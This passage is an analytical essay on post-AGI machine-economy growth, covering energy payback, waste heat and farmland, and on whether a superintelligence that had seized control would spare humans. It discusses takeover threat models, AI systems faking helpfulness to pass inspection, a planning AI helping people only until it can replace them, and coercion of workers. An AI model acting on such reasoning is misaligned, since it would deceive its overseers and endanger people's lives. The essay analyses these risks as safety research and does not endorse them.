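Robots make little difference because they would be cheap compared with the value of their work. A $30,000 robot that replaces $30-an-hour labor day and night would pay for itself in six weeks. However, if robots cost ten times as much and needed ten times as much computing, the 11 months would become about 18, a larger effect than Binder's article suggests.

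Growth could also be faster than in the table, because today's methods suit human workers. The third part of Binder's series leaves out things that only people need, such as offices and driver's cabs, and allows cheaper machines that wear out sooner. It also brings back some old methods, such as those of a 1947 steel mill, which used more workers and less machinery per tonne than a modern one. That would be an advantage if robots were cheap and machinery scarce. With all these changes, Binder's central estimate of the doubling time is four to eight months.

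### Energy payback time

No economy can grow faster than its energy supply for long, and it takes energy to build an energy supply. A power source's energy payback time is how long it takes to produce the energy used to make it. If a panel takes 100 megajoules to make and yields 10 megajoules a day, its payback time is ten days. If all its output went into making more panels, their number would double in about seven days, because the panels completed early would supply energy for making others before the ten days were up.

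Today's large solar farms take about a year to generate as much energy as it took to build them. The fourth part of Binder's series examines how short that time could become without speculative technology such as nanotechnology. Most of the material in a present-day panel helps it survive 25 years outdoors. In an economy that doubles every few months, a panel that lasts one year is good enough, so it can be much thinner. With help from an AI model, Binder designs a minimal system of thin panels, wiring and batteries. If the system sends power 1,000 kilometres and stores some for the night, it generates as much energy as it took to build in about ten days.

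That would allow a doubling in about a week if nothing else took energy or time. Counting the energy needed to build the factories raises the doubling time to 13 days, and counting the time needed to build them and process materials raises it to 16. After adding transport delays, Binder estimates that the shortest doubling time is between ten days and a month across the designs he considers.

This is a limit on how fast energy supply could grow, and the whole economy might grow much more slowly. Robots and computer chips need long supply chains and very precise manufacturing, and Binder accepts that they could hold growth back more than energy does. The design also relies on a type of solar cell that manufacturers don't yet make at scale. A doubling time of one year therefore has much better support than one of three weeks, although a superintelligence would presumably find improvements that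 Binder has not.

### What eight doublings would do to farmland

Binder's figures imply that panels on all of Earth's land would supply about 6,000 terawatts, 300 times what the world uses today. Energy use would reach that level after a little over eight doublings, which would take about eight years if each doubling took a year, or about six months if each took three weeks.

| Doublings | Power (terawatts) | Share of land needed | At one year each | At three weeks each |
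|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0.3% | start | start |
| 4 | 320 | 5% | 4 years | 12 weeks |
| 6 | 1,280 | 21% | 6 years | 18 weeks |
| 7 | 2,560 | 43% | 7 years | 21 weeks |
| 8 | 5,120 | 85% | 8 years | 24 weeks |

For most of this time, the panels could avoid farmland entirely. After four doublings, they would cover slightly less than the area of the Sahara. After six, nearly all of them could still fit on deserts and other barren ground, which make up about a fifth of all land. Crops and pasture cover about a third. After eight doublings, panels would have to cover about half of that farmland, even if they had already replaced every forest and covered every ice sheet. People would therefore go from having all their farmland to having at most half of it in about two doublings, which would take two years at one doubling a year or six weeks at three weeks per doubling.

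Farmland could come under pressure sooner than this. Sending power over long distances takes a lot of metal, and in Binder's design the payback time rises from about 10 days at 1,000 kilometres to 28 days at 3,000. If speed mattered, that would be a reason to put panels close to factories, many of which are now in farming regions, unless the factories moved to the desert. Mines, factories and roads would also take up space. But a system could choose to leave farmland alone and accept slower growth.

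Materials might run short before land does. At around 100 terawatts, the panels would use up known reserves of iodine and caesium, though Binder notes that seawater contains more iodine and that other designs could avoid caesium. By his figures, copper would run out when panels covered a bit over a quarter of the land, because covering all of it would take about 5,300 million tonnes and he lists only 1,500 million tonnes of resources. Binder himself expects copper to become a problem only once panels cover most of the land. Aluminium can replace copper in most electrical equipment, so a shortage would probably slow growth rather than stop it.

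In the three-week case, robots would also have to lay about 3 million square kilometres of panels, nearly the area of India, every day during the eighth doubling. Six months is best read as a limit set by energy alone, and nobody has shown that mining, transport and assembly could keep up with that pace.

The timeline also depends on how much of the present economy the machines start with. The eight doublings assume that they can use all 20 terawatts of today's energy. If they began with only the 55 gigawatts that data centres use, they would need about 17 doublings to reach 6,000 terawatts, which would roughly double the time available to people. Those doublings would take 17 years at one year each, or about a year at three weeks each. At the pace the IEA projects for data centres, they would take more than 80 years.

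These numbers lend some support to the separation view. The Sun gives off about two billion times as much light as reaches Earth, so a system would eventually have to expand into space to keep growing. But it could cover most of Earth's land in the first eight doublings, while capturing the Sun's whole output would take about 44. Unless it moved into space early, it would go through the growth that matters most to people before Earth's resources became unimportant to it.

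### Waste heat

Nuclear power would need far less land than solar panels, but waste heat would limit its growth. Nearly all the energy that people or machines use ends up as heat, which Earth has to radiate into space. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, put today's waste heat at about 0.04 watts per square metre of Earth's surface, compared with 2.7 watts from the extra greenhouse gases in the air. If non-solar power grew a hundredfold, which would take fewer than seven doublings, waste heat would reach 4 watts per square metre, roughly the same heating effect as doubling the carbon dioxide in the air.

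Balbi and Lingam estimate the warming with a simple balance between the heat that enters and leaves the planet:

ΔT = T × [(1 + Q/F)^(1/4) − 1]

T is Earth's average temperature of 288 kelvin (15 °C), Q is the waste heat per square metre, and F is the sunlight that Earth absorbs, about 238 watts per square metre. The formula uses a power of one quarter because the heat a planet radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature. For a hundredfold increase in waste heat, the formula gives 1.2 °C of warming. Nine doublings would bring about 6 °C, which Balbi and Lingam treat as enough to risk a worldwide collapse of biodiversity if it happened quickly. Ten would bring 12 °C, at which large areas could become uninhabitable for humans and most other mammals. Twelve would bring about 40 °C, close to the point where the planet might start to lose its water.

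The formula leaves out feedbacks, such as the extra water vapour that warmer air holds, so the eventual warming would probably be greater. The standard estimate for doubled carbon dioxide, with feedbacks, is about 3 °C. But the oceans take decades to warm fully, so if the build-out took less than ten years, much of the warming from the early doublings would come after it ended.

Balbi and Lingam found that energy use growing by about 1% a year, which doubles it every 70 years, would make an Earth-like planet uninhabitable within roughly 1,000 years of the start of its industrial age. Nachtrieb and Smith use 15% a year, the recent growth rate of data centres' power demand, and calculate that Earth's surface would reach the boiling point of water in 67 years. This is too soon even on their own assumptions, because they apply the 15% to all the world's energy use from the start, while they put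 AI's share of electricity at only 1.5%. Whatever the growth rate, though, the surface would reach that temperature after energy use had doubled about 14 times. The heavy hydrogen in seawater could in principle power fusion reactors for more than thirty doublings, so a machine economy that ran on fusion would overheat Earth long before it ran out of fuel.

A solar panel adds heat to Earth only if it reflects less light than whatever it covers, because sunlight warms the ground whether or not anyone collects it. Suppose 200 watts of sunlight fall on a square metre of pasture that reflects 20% of it. If a panel that reflects 10% replaces the pasture, the site absorbs 180 watts instead of 160, so Earth gains 20 watts. The panel might supply 40 watts of electricity, which also turns into heat, but that is already part of the 180. A nuclear plant that supplied the same 40 watts would release about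 120 watts of new heat, since most reactors turn only a third of their heat into electricity.

Even in Balbi and Lingam's idealised case, with perfectly black and perfectly efficient panels, solar power adds about 30% as much heat as other sources would for the same power. Real panels do worse on bright ground. If the panel in the example replaced desert sand that reflected 40% of the light, Earth would gain 60 watts, more than the panel's electrical output. Panels would therefore warm the planet most in deserts, where they would displace the least food production. Even at the 20 watts of the pasture example, panels on all land would add about 6 watts per square metre averaged over the whole Earth, which is more than a doubling of carbon dioxide would add. Balbi and Lingam warn that the real effects are complicated, as some studies of large solar farms have found local warming and others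 cooling.

Machines have reason to avoid overheating the planet, because computers and factories need cooling. But they could probably tolerate temperatures that would kill crops and people, so they might not limit the heating soon enough to protect anyone.

### Why growth might be slower

The existing economy is not set up for rapid growth. Machinery makes up about 1% of US output but would make up 17% in the fastest-growing version of the economy. The second part of Binder's series models the shift between these two economies while holding people's consumption at today's level. With plausible construction delays, energy output would double about four years after full automation and double again about two years later. Eight doublings would take roughly twelve years instead of eight. The model already assumes full automation, and in practice the delay could be longer because investors might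 hesitate and the first robot factories might work badly.

Chip production could delay the machine economy's growth further. A reader commenting on the first part of Binder's LessWrong series argued that advanced chip production might be the main obstacle because it is so complex and slow to expand. Binder replied that chips are only a small part of the equipment the economy would need, but conceded that he had not looked at the question in detail and that the problem could be hidden inside a larger sector of his model. This seems to me a real gap if we read the model as a forecast, since an industry can be small in dollars and still be very hard to copy.

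Some tasks may also prove hard to automate. Binder argues that this matters less than it seems, because people freed from other work could do them. If humans still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twenty-fold before it ran short of workers. If energy use grew in proportion, it would reach about 400 terawatts, which would require solar panels on 7% of the land. Binder expects that machines would have learned the remaining tasks by then. If they had not, growth would slow while most farmland was still intact, so a few tasks that machines could not do might matter enormously to people, even though they would hardly affect the early boom.

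Another reader asked who would buy all the output, since nobody needs a new car every other day. While humans are in control, their wants limit growth to some extent, although a military race between states could absorb almost any amount of production. A misaligned superintelligence that had seized control would not need customers, because it could use the output for its own goals.

Laws, too, restrain growth only while people can enforce them. Binder thinks regulation would slow an industrial explosion but not prevent it, because any country that allowed the robots would soon be far richer and stronger than its neighbours. He may be right, but input-output tables provide no evidence for this political prediction.

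The broadest objection to Binder's analyses is that they show an industrial explosion is possible "but say very little about its likelihood," as the person who shared Moorhouse's interview with him, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), wrote on the EA Forum. This objection seems fair. Most economists expect AI to add a few percentage points to growth at best, and Binder says this amounts to predicting that full automation won't happen, which "may be right".

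If it did happen, people would probably have some warning. In Binder's model, the output of machinery and metals doubles within months of full automation, but energy output takes years to double. A sudden boom in machine tools and steel would therefore come well before solar panels reached farmland. The amount of warning would depend on the doubling time. At three weeks per doubling, governments might have only a few months to respond.

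## What would it cost a superintelligence to leave humans alive?

A superintelligence with enough machines to cover the world's farmland might still leave that land alone, though it would then have less energy and grow more slowly. Some researchers argue that a system with no concern for people would give up nothing to keep them alive. Others reply that a system would have to give up so little that very slight concern would be enough.

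### The argument from indifference

Nate Soares, who helped prove the "cheap lunch" theorem, applies the same reasoning to Earth's living things in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023). He argues that an indifferent system would burn them for fuel if that yielded more energy than it took to collect them, no matter how much energy it could also get from asteroids.

A superintelligence might gain little energy by burning all life on land. Soares recalls, without having rechecked the figure, that burning a square metre of the living world yields about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight there. By that figure, burning all of it would yield about as much energy as the land receives from ten days of sunlight. But extra energy early on could get probes to distant galaxies sooner, including some that would otherwise move out of reach.

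The system could also kill everyone without touching Earth by building a Dyson sphere, a shell or swarm of collectors around the Sun that captures all its light. Earth would then freeze. Soares adds that people who had built one superintelligence might build a rival, which gives the first one a reason to attack them regardless of how valuable their land is.

The conclusion follows if the system is indifferent. Soares believes it probably would be, but treats that as a claim that needs its own defence.

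### How small the price could be

Paul Christiano replied in the comments that the argument needs numbers. He guesses that killing humans would gain an AI system between a billionth and a trillionth of its long-run resources, mostly by saving time. Growing as fast as possible would wreck the human habitat, and keeping Earth livable would delay the system by closer to a month than a year. He considers the energy in living things negligible compared with this delay.

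Delay costs a superintelligence something because the universe is expanding. A signal sent from Earth today could eventually reach places that are now up to 16.5 billion light years away, according to Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*. The expansion is speeding up, so galaxies keep passing beyond that limit. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, puts the loss at about one part in five billion a year. A month's delay therefore costs about one part in 60 billion, which is within Christiano's range, and even ten years would cost only two billionths. (The standard model of cosmology predicts this acceleration, though Ord notes that it isn't settled science.)

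A tiny share can still be a large amount. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, a 2025 essay, puts the number of galaxies within reach at about 4 billion. One part in 60 billion of that is a fifteenth of a galaxy, or billions of stars if the galaxy is like ours. An indifferent system would not give up that much for nothing, but one that cared slightly about people might, because it would still have nearly all of the 4 billion galaxies.

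Ryan Greenblatt reached a similar estimate in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), which he describes as low-effort notes on a very speculative topic. He thinks keeping people alive would probably delay a system's expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. The delay would lose it well under a billionth of its eventual resources.

Greenblatt also points out that saving people takes fewer resources than saving Earth. A system could boil the oceans and destroy the living world while keeping people in a shelter. It could use even less by scanning their brains and running them as software, which might require about a trillionth of its resources. Greenblatt counts this as death if the person would not have agreed to it. He thinks preserving Earth would probably still require less than a billionth of the system's resources, but a system that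 cared only slightly about people might choose one of the options that uses less.

Neither Christiano nor Greenblatt shows how he arrived at a month, but the growth figures for a machine economy allow a rough check. A system that put solar panels on all land except farmland would have about two-thirds of the energy it could have had, so it would be about 0.6 of a doubling behind. The delay would be seven months if its economy doubled every year, or 12 days if it doubled every three weeks.

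Protecting the climate could cause a longer delay. If the system had to stop at a fifth of the land to keep Earth from overheating, it would fall a little over two doublings behind. That is more than two years if the economy doubles once a year, and less than seven weeks at the faster rate. An estimate of one month is therefore too low for the slower rate. But a two-year delay would lose the system only 0.4 billionths of the reachable galaxies, so the error hardly affects Christiano's conclusion.

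### Would slight concern be enough?

Let c be the share of its long-run resources that a system would lose by sparing humans, and w the largest share it would give up for their survival. It spares them if

w > c

The system Soares describes is indifferent to human survival, so w is zero and it would not spare humans however small c is. Christiano argues that if c is one part in 60 billion, a w of one part in a billion is more than enough for a system to spare them. They disagree mainly about the size of w.

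In 2024 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Soares, argued that even if sparing humanity took only a tiny share of a superintelligence's resources, that would be no reason to expect it to do so. Earth intercepts about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light, so a superintelligence with a Dyson sphere would lose only that fraction by leaving a gap for Earth. The same share of Bernard Arnault's fortune, then about $170 billion, is about $77. Yudkowsky observes that Arnault would not send a stranger $77 just because he could easily afford it.

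This is a good answer to people who think the size of the solar system makes us safe. It is a weaker answer to Christiano, who never claimed that a superintelligence with no concern for us would spare us just because doing so took few resources. The analogy also makes refusal look more likely than it may be. Eight billion people could each ask Arnault for $77, which would come to over $600 billion, whereas humanity would be making a single request. Rich people also give money away, but to causes they choose, so whether a superintelligence would spare us still depends on what it cares about.

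Christiano thinks an AI system would quite likely care slightly about humans. Humanity would gladly spend more than a trillionth of its resources, about $100 a year, on protecting the environment, helping aliens or respecting gods that most people doubt exist. A mind with many untidy preferences could easily have some small wish to spare the civilisation that made it. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* adds that training on human writing might leave an AI system with about as much concern for us as we would have for a civilisation of intelligent octopuses. Few people would want to wipe out such a civilisation if sparing it were safe and took few resources.

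In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a little concern would not help much unless it were exactly the right kind. A system with a small preference for keeping humans would have other preferences too, so it might edit the humans to suit itself, just as people who love nature might want to remove parasites that eat animals alive. It might grant everyone's wishes without safeguards, and someone would wish for the end of humanity. It might also decide that all animals count equally and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals.

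These examples are better evidence against a good future than against survival, since people are still alive in several of them. Part of the dispute is about definitions. Soares does not count an improved copy of humanity as survival, and many people would agree. But Christiano's claim only requires the AI to prefer leaving existing people alone, which is a simpler preference than wanting to give them everything they would want on reflection.

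Nobody has a good way to measure w in advance. Greenblatt thinks there is about an 85% chance that a system that had seized power would have at least a small motive to keep humans alive, either because of its own preferences or because others might reward it. A reader who shared many of his intuitions put the chance at no more than 10–15%. Because these estimates are so far apart, it would be unwise to rely on a system's slight concern for humans to protect them.

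### Comparative advantage

Another hope is that a superintelligence would keep people alive to trade with them, even if it did not care about them. This hope relies on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose that a machine and a human both want motors and cables, and each can make either.

| | Motors per day | Cables per day |
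|---|---|---|
| Machine | 60 | 60 |
| Human | 1 | 10 |

The machine gives up one motor for every cable it makes, while the human gives up only a tenth of a motor. So the human could spend the day making 10 cables and trade them for 5 motors, four more than the human could have made alone. The machine would have had to give up 10 motors to make those cables itself, so the trade saves it 5.

The example assumes that there is only one machine and that its time is scarce. *Comparative advantage and AI* objects that an AI system could keep adding copies of itself until energy and land were scarce instead. Suppose each machine uses 60 units of energy a day, and the land that feeds the human could supply 500 units a day under solar panels. The human can use that land to make 10 cables a day. Machines powered by it would make 500, so the human could never earn enough to pay the rent. A reader of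 the article notes that the economist Noah Smith, who expects comparative advantage to preserve human jobs, makes an exception for this case, in which people have to outbid AI systems for electricity and farmland.

Comparative advantage also assumes that both sides are free to refuse. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, a 2024 reply to Yudkowsky's essay, measures the gains from trade against being left alone. If England could conquer Portugal, it would still have a reason to divide the work efficiently, but the theory does not imply that the Portuguese would be better off. Horses could not leave. According to one reader of the post, their number in the United States fell from about 20 million in 1912 to 4.5 million in 1959, after cars and tractors had replaced them.

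People and machines might trade a great deal before this happened. European colonists bought furs, deerskins and land from Native Americans, and Massachusetts at times accepted their shell beads as legal currency, but the colonists still took most of the continent. Trade could keep humans alive for as long as their work was worth more to the system than their land. After that, they would depend on its concern for them. American horses, whose number has recovered to about 6.7 million, are still here, as Soares says, because some people enjoy having them around.

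### How the price changes as the system grows

Christiano and Greenblatt measure the resources a superintelligence would give up by leaving humans alive as a share of everything it might eventually own. A young system would own very little, and the share would be much larger if measured against what it could reach at the time.

At the start, people use almost all the available energy. If a system had only the data centres' share, seizing the rest would be equivalent to doubling its energy supply more than eight times. Keeping people alive would mean forgoing less energy than this, because they could survive on much less than they use today. The system would probably also need people to run the power stations for some time.

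A superintelligence would give up little by leaving farmland alone while the deserts still had room for solar panels. It would give up more as the other land filled up, and less again once it had built collectors in space. Panels on farmland could supply about 2,000 terawatts, a third of what panels on all land could supply.

| Power available elsewhere (terawatts) | Farmland's share of the total |
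|---|---|
| 4,000 (the rest of Earth's land) | 33% |
| 20,000 | 9% |
| 200,000 | 1% |
| 2,000,000 | 0.1% |
| The Sun's whole output | far less than a billionth |

The share a superintelligence would give up by leaving humans alive would fall from a third to 1% in between five and six doublings, if it could get its industry into space. That would take more than five years if each doubling took a year, or about four months if each took three weeks. For most of that time, farmland would still be valuable enough that a system that cared only slightly about people might take it.

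A patient system would have less reason to kill humans. If it was sure of reaching other galaxies, giving up a third of Earth's energy for a while would delay it by months, and it would lose less than a billionth of what it would eventually have. But it would have to be confident that nothing would stop it in the meantime. If sparing people raised its chance of being destroyed by one in a million, that would reduce the resources it could expect to have by 60,000 times as much as a month's delay would.

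Christiano accepts that killing most humans might be the easiest way for a weak AI system to win a conflict. He thinks humans would pose a negligible threat to a very powerful one, because it could guard against them with much less than a trillionth of its resources. Leaving humans alive would therefore also expose an AI to some risk, which would be greatest early on.

### Impatience and races

Even a secure system might lose a lot from a month's delay if it was impatient. Suppose it valued any result 10% less for each year it had to wait. A month's delay would then reduce the value of its plans by about 0.9%, roughly 500 million times one part in 60 billion. Greenblatt notes that such impatience would also make a takeover less likely, because a takeover takes time and much of its value would be lost by the end.

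In a race between AI systems, even a patient system could lose a lot by delaying for a month. Suppose two systems of equal size double every three weeks, and one stops growing for a month to protect people. Its rival would become 2.7 times its size. If they later divided the solar system in proportion to their size, the careful system would get 27% of it instead of half. If they doubled only once a year, it would still get more than 48%. So a race puts people in more danger when growth is fast, although faster growth also means that a system with no rivals loses less by holding back.

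Christiano considers conflict between AI systems the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. A few days' lead can greatly increase one system's share of resources, even though it adds almost nothing to the total that the systems will eventually have. They could avoid this conflict by agreeing to slow down together, if each could check that the others had slowed down. Soares expects one system to gain a decisive advantage so early that any such struggle would be short. If he is right, the winner could soon spare people without losing ground to rivals, and their survival would depend on whether it cared about them at all.

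An AI system that cared slightly about humans could also simply neglect to keep them alive. Greenblatt points out that people and organisations almost never get around to their very smallest priorities, however little these require, and an AI system might be no better. Once it had destroyed the conditions people need to live, it could not correct the oversight.

Soares's argument holds at every stage for a completely indifferent system, which would not give up even a billionth of its resources to keep humans alive. For a system that cares slightly about humans, Christiano's argument is convincing once the system is secure, has no serious rivals and can get most of what it wants from space. A young system might meet none of these conditions, so a degree of concern that would reliably protect people later could easily fail to protect them during the transition.

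## Does dependence on humans protect them while it lasts?

In *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter published in a New Zealand newspaper in June 1863, Samuel Butler predicted that machines would come to rule the world and keep people much as people keep horses and dogs. He thought it reasonable to suppose that "the machines will treat us kindly", because they would need people to feed them, repair them and help them reproduce. If he was right, this dependence would give people some protection early in the transition, when sparing them would otherwise take up a large share of the resources a superintelligence could reach.

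Butler expected machines to depend completely on people only until they could reproduce by themselves, which he thought was a long way off. He did not find this dependence comforting, and ended his letter by calling for the destruction of every machine. His comparison with animals is only partly reassuring, since people depend on sheep but also eat them. A machine that needs people has a reason to keep enough of them alive and working, but not necessarily to do more than that.

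### What AI systems still need from people

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, calls a population of AI systems self-sufficient if it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely after every human had died. The population includes the factories, power stations and robots that support it. At present it would need people for at least five kinds of work:

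- **Chip making.** Workers turn very pure quartz into silicon wafers and etch the wafers into chips. Thousands of specialists in Taiwan know things about particular machines that no textbook contains.
- **Power.** People run the power stations and the grid.
- **Repair.** Machines wear out, and somebody has to find the fault and replace the part.
- **Construction.** Data centres need electricians, pipefitters, welders and labourers. According to CSIS's *GenAI’s Human Infrastructure Challenge*, industry leaders increasingly see labour as a limit on growth, alongside chips and power.
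- **Mining.** Even if robots did 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, a person would have to be there for the remaining 1%.

AI Impacts, a research group, points out that an AI system that killed everyone in an economy like today's would therefore probably destroy itself too. This is a good reason to doubt stories in which a system wipes out humanity next year from inside a data centre. But dependence on humans would not stop a system that misjudged how long it could last alone.

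So far, machines can do very little of this work unaided. Farms have far more machinery than they had in the year 1000, but if nobody could work on them, output would still fall to zero. The same is true of every major industry, according to Cotra's newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. It describes three stages an industry could pass through. In the first, machines can produce at least something without people. In the second, losing the AI would reduce output more than losing the people would. In the third, output would rise if the people left, because their work is no longer worth the food they eat. Cotra thinks AI research is close to the first stage, though a research effort run only by AI agents would probably still stall within weeks. Making chips and power without people would come later.

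Some of the best tests so far of how AI handles messy real-world work involve small businesses. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) describes a real café and shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork on their own, though the staff are still human.

In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree about how soon AI could do without humans. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Lee, a journalist who has written about self-driving cars and delivery robots, gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he thinks there is a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

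Cotra and Lee disagree partly about what holds robots back. Manufacturers already make thousands of humanoid robots, but these are not yet very useful. Cotra suspects that the main problem is their control software, which is improving quickly. Lee thinks their hands, their energy use and how often they break down are also problems. He points to a company whose sidewalk delivery robots already worked well six years ago and needed no major breakthrough, yet still aren't everywhere. This example is a fair warning about forecasts that assume a working prototype will soon be in mass use. It is weaker evidence about a world with a superintelligence, which could work on the engineering and might not need to make a profit.

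Dependence could also stop protecting most people well before it ended. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people, at most about 1% of humanity, are now needed to sustain the world's AI systems. The true number may be larger, because those workers also need food and medicine. If the number fell to a few thousand, an AI system might be able to coerce or recruit enough people and do without everyone else. Lee thinks an AI could in theory run a whole society through workers with cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace them. A takeover could therefore happen while humans still do the physical work.

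### Helping humans as insurance

Butler's argument has another gap. A healthy human population benefits every AI system, including those that do nothing for people, so dependence alone gives helpful systems no advantage. Lo and Zhao show how natural selection could still favour helpful systems if people choose which systems to repair.

Their model divides AI systems into lineages, such as all the copies of one company's model. The copies in a lineage share software and infrastructure, so they can fail together. Each cycle of training and deployment lasts from a few months to a year and carries a small chance that a software flaw, power shortage or shutdown hits them all. A copy then survives only if people restore it or the lineage can restore itself. Lo and Zhao call a copy "self-directed" if it does nothing for people.

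The model uses these symbols:

- f is the share of a lineage's copies that help people.
- p is the chance of a shared failure in each cycle.
- c is the share of its resources that a copy gives up by helping.
- s is the accuracy of people's choices. They restore a helpful copy with probability s and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s.
- r = 2s − 1 is the difference between those two probabilities.
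- h_H is the number of copies that carry on for each one people restore, and h_A is the number per copy that the lineage can restore by itself.
- m is the number of new copies that one self-directed copy can pay for in a normal cycle.

Growth compounds from one cycle to the next, so the lineage that wins in the long run is the one with the highest average logarithm of growth:

p × log[h_A + (1 − s)h_H + f r h_H] + (1 − p) × log[m(1 − cf)]

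The first bracket gives growth in a cycle with a failure, and the second gives growth in a normal cycle. Raising f makes the first larger and the second smaller. The best share, f*, is

f* = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/r − (1 − p)(h_A/h_H)/r

or the nearest value between 0 and 1 if the formula gives a result outside that range. The first term is the value of helping as insurance. The second subtracts for help that people give to self-directed copies by mistake, and the third for the lineage's ability to restore itself. If people restore copies at random, s is 1/2 and selection favours no helping at all, however much the AI depends on them.

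Suppose each cycle has a 5% chance of failure, helping takes 10% of a copy's resources, people choose perfectly and the lineage cannot restore itself. Then f* = 0.05/0.10 = 0.5, so the most successful lineage has half its copies helping people. The table shows why, using twenty cycles with one failure. It assumes that each restored copy continues as one copy, and it gives sizes relative to that of a wholly self-directed lineage just before the failure.

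| Share of copies that help | Size after 19 normal cycles | Size after the failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.83 | 0.08 |
| 25% | 0.62 | 0.15 |
| 50% | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| 100% | 0.14 | 0.14 |

The self-directed lineage grows fastest until the failure, but then nobody restores it. The lineage in which every copy helps loses nothing in the failure, but it grows too slowly beforehand. The mixed lineage wins even if none of its copies care about people or understand why it wins.

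### How the protection fails

People may reward the wrong systems. In the example, the favoured share falls from 50% to 38% if people choose correctly 90% of the time, to 18% if they do so 80% of the time, and to zero below about 74%. Rewarding helpful systems in normal times would reduce this problem, because selection favours helping in full once the extra reward covers the resources that helping uses.

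Punishing self-directed systems too heavily can favor systems that fake helpfulness. In one case that Lo and Zhao model, helping takes 10% of a system's resources, faking help takes 15%, and people misjudge one honest system in ten. Genuinely helpful systems do best only if the penalty removes between about 12% and 56% of a system's growth. With a weaker penalty, openly self-directed systems do best. With a stronger one, fakers do best, because Lo and Zhao assume that fakers always pass inspection while honest systems sometimes fail it.

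A lineage may also learn to restore itself. In the example, if it could do this 53% as well as people can, it would gain nothing by helping them, even if people chose perfectly. This is far short of full self-sufficiency. If self-repair required resources, the lineage could also stop helping suddenly. In the example, each unit of resources used to help people yields ten units of restoration. If self-repair yielded nine, the lineage would do best to use 5% of all resources to help people and none for self-repair. If it yielded eleven, the lineage would do best to switch the whole 5% to self-repair. A small improvement in repair technology could therefore end the helping altogether, without a gradual decline that people might notice.

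Growth in the number of AI systems can have the same effect without any new technology. Suppose people can restore only a fixed number of copies, and a lineage can at first restore itself 5% as well as they can. Once the lineage has grown about tenfold, which takes fewer than four doublings, people can restore so small a share of its copies that earning their help is no longer worthwhile. This applies to work that increases with the number of copies, such as replacing burnt-out hardware, but not to software patches, because the same patch can repair every copy.

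Finally, people may leave it to others to find out which systems are really helpful, because everyone benefits from the result. In the model, people who do this work leave fewer descendants than those who don't, and eventually disappear, unless they get some extra benefit from it. Even then, the practice can survive only once enough people take part. Human generations are far too slow for this to matter during a transition of a few years, but the same incentive could quickly lead a company to stop paying for careful checks, so governments might have to require or fund them.

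### When some help is too little

The share of helpful copies that is best for a lineage may be too small for people. Let b be the benefit of a helpful copy to human population growth and d the harm from a self-directed one. If AI's influence keeps growing with its numbers, the human population can hold up only if

f > d/(b + d)

If self-directed copies do twice as much harm as helpful ones do good, at least two-thirds of copies must help, so the 50% in the example would not be enough. If AI systems could also restore themselves well enough to outgrow humanity without its help, the human population would shrink towards zero.

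Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 random combinations of settings to test how often selection favours enough helping. Even in the favourable case, where AI cannot restore itself, selection did so in only 2.4% of draws. Rewarding helpful systems in normal times raised that share to as much as 36%. The ranges of settings were illustrative, so 2.4% is not an estimate of humanity's chances. But in this model, dependence produces enough help only under fairly special conditions.

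Even too little help need not lead to human extinction if AI cannot restore itself at all. As the human population falls, people can restore fewer AI copies, so each failure destroys more of the AI population. With fewer AI systems per person, people suffer less harm and their numbers can recover. Lo and Zhao prove that, under their assumptions, the human population then cannot dwindle to zero. In one of their simulations, the AI population grew, humans declined, the AI population collapsed, and humans recovered before AI began to grow again.

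This is less comforting than it sounds because the proof sets no minimum for the human population. It could fall to a few hundred people, who in reality might not recover. The proof also assumes that the harm shrinks as the AI population shrinks. But an engineered disease could keep killing people after the last data centre lost power, and a ruined climate would not recover when the machines stopped.

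### If the AI can plan

The model describes selection over many cycles, and the transition may not include many. If each cycle lasts three months to a year, ten years would include 10 to 40 cycles. At a failure rate of 5% per cycle, that means between zero and a few failures. In Lo and Zhao's simulations of how selection changes a population after human control ends, the population typically took 600 to 2,200 cycles to get close to the favoured share, or 150 to 550 years at three months per cycle. People could choose which models to keep much faster than this, but then the protection would come from their choices.

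Copies may also act together. Lo and Zhao consider the extreme case in which every copy in a lineage does the same thing in each cycle. The lineage then can't have half its copies help while the other half grows, so it does best by helping completely or not at all. With the numbers from the example, it would stop helping once it could restore itself about 16% as well as people can, instead of 53%.

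A superintelligence that planned ahead would differ even more from the model. While it needed people to repair it, it would have a reason to help them whatever its goals were, so people could not tell from its behaviour whether it cared about them. It could use that time to develop replacements for them. It could then stop helping at once, whereas selection would take many cycles to remove helpful systems. People might choose accurately throughout, in the sense of rewarding systems that behave well, and still have no protection once they were replaced.

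*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) treats the AI as a single party that bargains with humanity over resources. Let θ be the fraction of its full output that the AI could produce without people. If the AI doesn't care about people and has nothing to fear from them, it will give them at most a share 1 − θ of all resources, because their cooperation is worth no more than that to it. Suppose people need 10% of resources to live as well as they did before AI. Once the AI can produce more than 90% of its output alone, it won't agree to give them that much, even though it still needs them to reach full output. People need a smaller share to survive than to live that well, so the AI's dependence on them should protect their survival for longer.

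People might also get much less than the most the AI would pay for their work. If the AI is a strong bargainer, it only needs to offer enough to keep them working. If it can buy the same work from several groups, they undercut one another until each is no better off than if it had refused. An electrician who is easy to replace has little leverage over the AI. The chip specialists in Taiwan have more, but they might use it to benefit themselves rather than humanity as a whole.

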